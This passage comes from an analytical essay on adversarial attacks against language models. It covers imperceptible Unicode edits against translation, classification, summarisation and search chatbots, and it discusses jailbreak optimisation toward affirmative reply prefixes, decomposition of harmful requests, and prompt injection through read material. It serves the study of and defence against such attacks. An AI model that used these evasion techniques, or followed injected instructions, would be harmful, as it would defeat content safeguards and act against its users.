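holds whenever the altered text x′ has any similarity at all to the original x. That is too lenient, and Michel and colleagues say that classification needs a different threshold. With a threshold of 1.8, for example, a flipped label would count only if the two texts had a similarity above 0.8. The only uncertain quantity in classification is the similarity of the inputs, whereas in translation the damage to the output is uncertain too.

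### Invisible edits on five tasks

A fair comparison between tasks needs an edit that leaves the right answer unchanged on all of them. Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, used edits that readers cannot see. Computers store text as numeric codes, and different codes can produce the same text on screen. The attack uses this in four ways:

- An invisible character has a code but takes up no space.
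- A lookalike, or homoglyph, replaces a letter with one from elsewhere that looks the same, such as the Cyrillic "А" for the Latin "A".
- A reordering stores letters in the wrong order, with control characters that make the screen show them in the right one. These characters exist for mixing scripts that run left to right and right to left.
- A deletion adds a letter followed by a backspace, so the letter vanishes from view but stays in the stored text.

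The attack needs only the model's outputs. It starts with 32 random sets of edits and improves them with a genetic search over up to ten rounds. For translation, it looks for the output with the greatest edit distance from the original translation. These are the results with up to five edits per text:

| Task | Goal | Texts | Result | Average time per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-to-French translation | Any change | 500 | BLEU fell further as the number of edits rose | 432 seconds |
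| Entailment | Any wrong label | 500 | Accuracy fell sharply after one edit | 51 seconds |
| Entailment | A chosen label | 100 | Up to 80.0% success | – |
| Toxic comments | "Not toxic" | 250 | Performance fell by up to 75% | 18 seconds |
| Entity recognition | A chosen label | 500 | Up to 90.2% success | – |
| Emotion in short texts | A chosen label | 500 | Up to 79.2% success | – |

The success rates for chosen labels include some cases that need no attack. Boucher and colleagues targeted every possible label in turn, including the correct one, so an accurate entailment model would meet the goal about 33% of the time without any edits. With six emotion labels, the figure is about 17%. An attack on entity recognition counted as a success if any word received the chosen label, which may already be true of the unedited sentence.

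In one example, a single invisible character inside "about" changed the French translation of "And I think about my father." The correct "Et je pense à mon père" became a sentence containing "un bout de course", and BLEU fell from 100 to 19.3. The model had apparently processed "a" and "bout" separately, and "bout" is also a French word. With five edits, the output was mostly "Et" repeated dozens of times, and BLEU was 0.9. A fall in BLEU is better evidence of a mistake here than after a word swap, which can change the correct translation.

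Text generators were therefore not obviously safer than classifiers. The tasks can't be ranked by vulnerability from these results, because the models, texts and scores also differed. Invisible characters affected the translation and entailment models but not the toxicity, entity and emotion models. Boucher and colleagues suspect that the unaffected models discard such characters or had seen them in training. Neither explanation depends on whether a model outputs a label or a sentence.

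The weakness also comes more from how computers store text than from language. When Boucher and colleagues turned each altered sentence into an image and used software to read the text back, they blocked every attack on the translation model except some that used lookalike characters. The software's reading errors lowered BLEU on clean text by 6.2%.

#### The same edits on summaries

Boucher, Pajola and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Big Brother*, used these edits on three summarisation models and 500 news articles. They began by altering the whole text, for instance with an invisible character after every letter, then removed as many edits as they could while keeping the summary very different from the original one. The BLEU score between the two summaries averaged between 3 and 16 out of 100, even for the two models they had not used in the search.

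One of their examples shows why that figure is hard to interpret. The original summary of an article said that the director Michelle MacLaren was leaving the film "Wonder Woman". The new summary begins with a stray fragment about golden lassos but goes on to say that MacLaren and the studio "have decided not to move forward with the movie". The BLEU score was about 1 out of 100, although both summaries report the main news. Invisible edits preserve the meaning of the input, but a different summary is not necessarily a bad one.

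Boucher, Pajola and colleagues also wrote that they knew of no earlier attacks on summarisation, although Seq2Sick had appeared five years before. Such attacks were evidently little known as well as rare.

### Five explanations and what they predict

Few sources say why classifiers received more attention. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a classifier's limited number of outputs "may explain" why most work had been on image classification. Han and colleagues note that almost none of the existing attacks carried over directly to parsers and taggers, because small edits often change the correct output.

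*Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes early research on adversarial attacks as having clear goals, such as causing a misclassification, and simple measures, such as accuracy. Two other explanations for the focus on classifiers, shared tools and attackers' motives, are inferences from how researchers worked and which systems people have tried to fool.

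| Explanation | Origin | What should follow if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| A flipped label is easy to define | Rando and colleagues, about classification in general | Other tasks with easily checked outputs, such as tagging, should attract many attacks |
| Valid edits are harder to find when the output should track the input | Han and colleagues, about tagging and parsing | Researchers should avoid tasks where small edits change the right answer |
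| It is harder to search for a bad sequence than a bad label | Cheng and colleagues, with image classifiers in mind | Attacks on generators should fail more often or cost more |
| Shared data sets and toolkits favour repetition | Inference | The gap should appear or widen once the tools exist |
| Spam and moderation filters give attackers a motive | Inference | Filters should be the usual victims |

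#### Counting successes

Easily checked output does not fully explain why classifiers were attacked more than text generators. A program can check a tagger's output word by word, yet attacks on taggers are rarer than attacks on translation systems.

The explanation is better at accounting for the goals that attackers chose. An untargeted attack on a classifier succeeds if it produces any wrong label. Generators have no equivalent, and papers on generators more often included targeted attacks. Belinkov and Glass considered targeted attacks harder to make, so researchers probably did not choose them for convenience. They more likely chose them because a program can check whether a particular word appears in a translation.

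An attack can easily reuse the same edits across tasks, but it needs a different definition of success. For example, the version of the *Bad Characters* attack in the TextAttack software uses the same search method on every task but lists seven goal functions, including separate ones for classification, entity recognition and BLEU.

However, counting flipped labels can overstate an attack's success, because the altered text may no longer mean the same thing. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) distinguishes the usual success rate from a "real" one, which counts only altered texts that people judge to have kept their meaning. If an attack flips 90 labels out of 100 but only 45 of those texts keep their meaning, its usual rate is 90% and its real rate is 45%. The real rate is harder to estimate because it requires human judges. Classification was a convenient target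 partly because researchers often skipped human judging or did it on a small sample.

#### Keeping the right answer

The difficulty of finding valid edits cannot fully explain why classifiers were attacked more than text generators, because researchers who ignored this difficulty were unlikely to choose their tasks to avoid it. Zhang and colleagues warned that an edit must not change the correct output in sentiment analysis or reading comprehension, and found that few of the attacks they reviewed took this into account. Michel and colleagues made a similar complaint about attacks on sequence-to-sequence models.

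Entailment is also hard to explain this way. It became one of the standard tasks for word attacks, even though a small change of meaning can easily change the correct label.

Researchers could also use edits that mostly avoid the problem of finding valid changes to a text. Eger and colleagues noted in 2019 that swapping in visually similar characters requires no linguistic knowledge beyond the characters themselves, so the method applies across languages and tasks. Misspellings have much the same advantage, and Belinkov and Bisk had used them against translation systems in 2017. If finding valid edits had been the main obstacle, these methods should have done more to narrow the gap between attacks on classifiers and attacks on text generators.

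The explanation accounts more convincingly for which edits researchers used on which task. They mostly swapped words in attacks on sentiment classifiers, where a near-synonym rarely changes the correct label. For reading comprehension, where a swapped word can change the correct answer, they added sentences and left the original passage unchanged. Misspellings suited translation because a reader can recover the intended word, so the correct translation stays the same.

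Tagging and parsing were neglected even though their outputs are easy to check, perhaps partly because attackers could not simply reuse a popular synonym attack. They had to add safeguards, such as Han and colleagues' extra parsers.

#### Searching for errors

*Bad Characters* supports the idea that generators take longer to attack. With the same search settings, producing an adversarial example took about eight times as long for translation as for entailment, and 24 times as long as for toxic comment classification. Part of the difference may come from the models' sizes, but a translation model also has to write its output piece by piece. The search adds to the time by favouring outputs far from the original, which can be very long, like the string of repeated "Et"s.

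Cost also limited the tests on commercial services. Boucher and colleagues attacked Google's and Microsoft's translators with only 20 sentences and three rounds of search, compared with 50 sentences and the full ten rounds for Google's toxicity classifier.

Attacking a generator takes more effort but is still feasible. The edit distance between the old and new translations rises gradually as the output changes, so it can guide the attacker's search much as a classifier's confidence does. Confidence scores were not essential for attacking classifiers. When Boucher and colleagues gave the attack only the entailment model's labels, the highest success rate was 79.6%, compared with 80.0% when the attack also used the probabilities. The scores may matter more for synonym attacks, which have fewer permitted edits.

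The huge number of possible outputs that Cheng and colleagues emphasised mainly hinders an attacker who wants one exact sentence. The difficulty of searching therefore explains slower experiments and smaller samples, but not a lack of successful attacks.

#### Data sets and toolkits

The gap was already there in papers from 2016 to 2018, and TextAttack appeared in 2020, so toolkits cannot have caused it, though they may have helped to preserve it. The TextAttack documentation shows how to build a new attack in one line of code, using an attack on a Yelp review classifier as the example. It lists the original white-box version of Seq2Sick only as planned.

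Two papers show how a toolkit can influence research. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) describes TextAttack as the most popular library for attacks that change words or characters. Because the library returns at most one adversarial example per text, the paper adopts the same limit throughout. *Bad Characters* covers five tasks, but Boucher and colleagues used TextAttack to compare their edits with five earlier attacks only on entailment, and they made no similar comparison for translation. With ten edits per text, their attack did about as well as the earlier ones.

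Shared data sets are less of a difference between the tasks, because both had them. Michel and colleagues used a collection of translated talks because earlier attacks on translation had used it, just as researchers reused film reviews to compare attacks on classifiers. Shared data encouraged more work on whichever task researchers had already studied, which would have magnified an early lead for classification but does not explain how that lead began.

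#### Spam and moderation

Spammers and abusive users have an obvious reason to fool classifiers, and some use the same methods as researchers. *Fall of Giants* (2021) describes phishing emails discovered in 2018 that got past Microsoft's Office 365 filters with invisible characters in malicious links. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) reports that invisible and lookalike characters survive delivery by text message and look the same on Android phones and iPhones.

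In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) collected more than 600,000 altered spellings that people had written online. Attacks built from these spellings succeeded about 83% of the time against BERT and 91% against RoBERTa. Some of the spellings may have been jokes or mistakes, so the collection does not show how often people were trying to evade a filter.

The motive fits these studies well but not the most common experiments. Film reviews and entailment pairs were standard test material, and hardly anyone stands to gain from making a program misread an old film review. Of the seven data sets that Jin and colleagues used to test TextFooler, only the fake news set has an obvious adversary.

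The usual limits on edits also reflect real attacks poorly. A spammer can rewrite an entire message and doesn't need to keep 90% of the words. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) questions whether the small changes studied in research on defences, mostly for images, resemble realistic threats, and urges researchers to state their motivations explicitly.

Attackers also have motives to target systems other than classifiers. Boucher (2024), in *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains*, describes how someone promoting an unproven drug could hide extra characters in its name on social media. Anyone who copied the name into a search engine would then find mainly the promoter's own pages. In *Boosting Big Brother*, lookalike characters and reorderings changed nearly all the sources that two search chatbots, Microsoft's Bing and Google's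 Bard, cited in their answers. Motive better explains why work on filters has continued for two decades than why classifiers in general were attacked more than text generators.

### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

Rando and colleagues argue that the move to large language models has made adversarial problems harder. Their main example is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to produce content its developer has prohibited.

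Jailbreaks are harder to define because "harmful" has no formal definition. Early studies searched replies for certain phrases, and later ones mostly used another language model to judge the replies. It is also unclear which prompts should count as attacks. Asking a model to repeat a harmful passage may produce harmful text, but it reveals no new weakness.

Attacks on text generators are harder to find because an attacker has no direct measure of harm to maximise. With a classifier, the attacker can raise the loss on the correct label. With a chat model, some attackers maximise the probability that a reply begins with a phrase such as "Sure, I can help you with that", but a model can begin that way and then write nothing dangerous. Rando and colleagues cite evidence from 2024 that people found stronger attacks than automated searches did, so defenders cannot test a new defence just by running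 the strongest known search.

Evaluation is difficult partly because judges make mistakes. Many automated judges count any reply other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if its content is harmless. A defence that filters outputs much as the judge does can get a nearly perfect score and still make the same mistakes as the judge. People without specialist knowledge struggle to tell whether dangerous instructions would work. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so researchers may be unable to repeat an experiment on the same system.

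Defences are no easier to assess. A model that refuses every request is safe but useless, so researchers also have to measure whether a defended model can still do everything else users want.

This position paper supports its case with examples rather than measurements. Its account of the past also suits images better than text. Image attacks could limit how much each pixel changed, which reasonably guaranteed that the picture still showed the same thing. Text attacks never had such a guarantee, as the human studies of synonym swaps showed. The contrast between a simple past and a difficult present is therefore weaker for language tasks than Rando and colleagues suggest, though their points about judging free text still hold.

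### Why research on chat models grew anyway

Attacks on chat models' refusals became a major research subject even as measurement of these attacks got worse. This is the main evidence against the view that researchers once attacked classifiers more than text generators only because the results were easier to measure.

One possible reason is that a ban on harmful output does not depend on the input. An attack on an image classifier has to leave the correct label unchanged, so replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog does not count. But if a model must never give instructions for making explosives, then giving them is a failure whatever the prompt says. The attacker can invent a story, add nonsense or write a new request, and nobody has to check that the prompt kept its original meaning.

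Strict limits on meaning and grammar severely restrict an attack. TextFooler mostly stopped working when Morris and colleagues imposed them, but an attacker trying to get around a ban doesn't face them.

Rando and colleagues list the same freedom as one of the difficulties, because attacks and defences are hard to compare without a common limit on the attacker. Both views can be right, because the freedom makes attacks easier to find and progress harder to measure. A researcher can publish a striking new jailbreak without solving the measurement problem.

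However, whether an output is banned can depend on the input. Rando and colleagues note that an attacker can break a harmful request into harmless questions, in which case each answer may look harmless on its own. The input also matters in prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads for someone else. Sending an email, for example, is a failure only if the user did not want it sent. A program can still check whether the model sent the email, so this kind of attack has a clearer measure of success than most jailbreaks.

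The timing suggests that attacks on text generators did not become common simply because attackers no longer had to preserve a text's meaning. Wallace and colleagues' 2019 attack on GPT-2 already had a goal that did not depend on what the user wrote, but three years later *Robust Conversational Agents against Imperceptible Toxicity Triggers* noted that attacks on language generation were still scarce. They became much more common after companies had released chat models to the public with rules about what the models must not write.

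Those releases gave people a reason to break the rules and companies a reason to find the weaknesses first. Rando and colleagues accept that demonstrating an attack can be worthwhile when the potential harm is clear and immediate, even if nobody can measure it precisely. For scientific understanding, they recommend studying narrower, formally defined problems.

The growth in attacks fits best with attackers having a stronger motive and no longer having to preserve a text's meaning. The popularity of chat models alone does not explain it, because people also use the same models to translate and summarise, and attacks on those uses are still scarce. Easier access could also have contributed, since over the same period it became possible for anyone to attempt an attack by typing into a chat window, without code or access to a model's parameters. No source separates the effects of these changes.

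### Why translation led the older generation tasks

Translation's lead comes more from how much the input determines the output than from its automatic score and large collections of human references, which summarisation also had. A translation should convey everything in the source, so a missing sentence or a wrong temperature is clearly an error. A summary is supposed to leave things out, and a reply in a conversation can say almost anything relevant.

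Translation systems were also good enough to be worth attacking. An attack can make an output wrong only if it was right before, and making a poor output worse reveals little. Niu and Bansal's dialogue model did badly even on unaltered conversations, and at least one of the summaries that Seq2Sick altered made little sense before the attack.

Public translation services also gave attackers realistic targets. Belinkov and Glass mention a 2018 black-box attack on Google's system, and Boucher and colleagues found that examples made for Google's translator worked on Microsoft's, and vice versa.

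These reasons are inferences. Researchers may have attacked translation more simply because more people were working on it. This is consistent with Belinkov and Glass's catalogue of challenge sets, where translation was as common as entailment. But the catalogue had no sets for sentiment, a frequent target of attacks, so general interest in a task is a poor guide to how often researchers attacked it.
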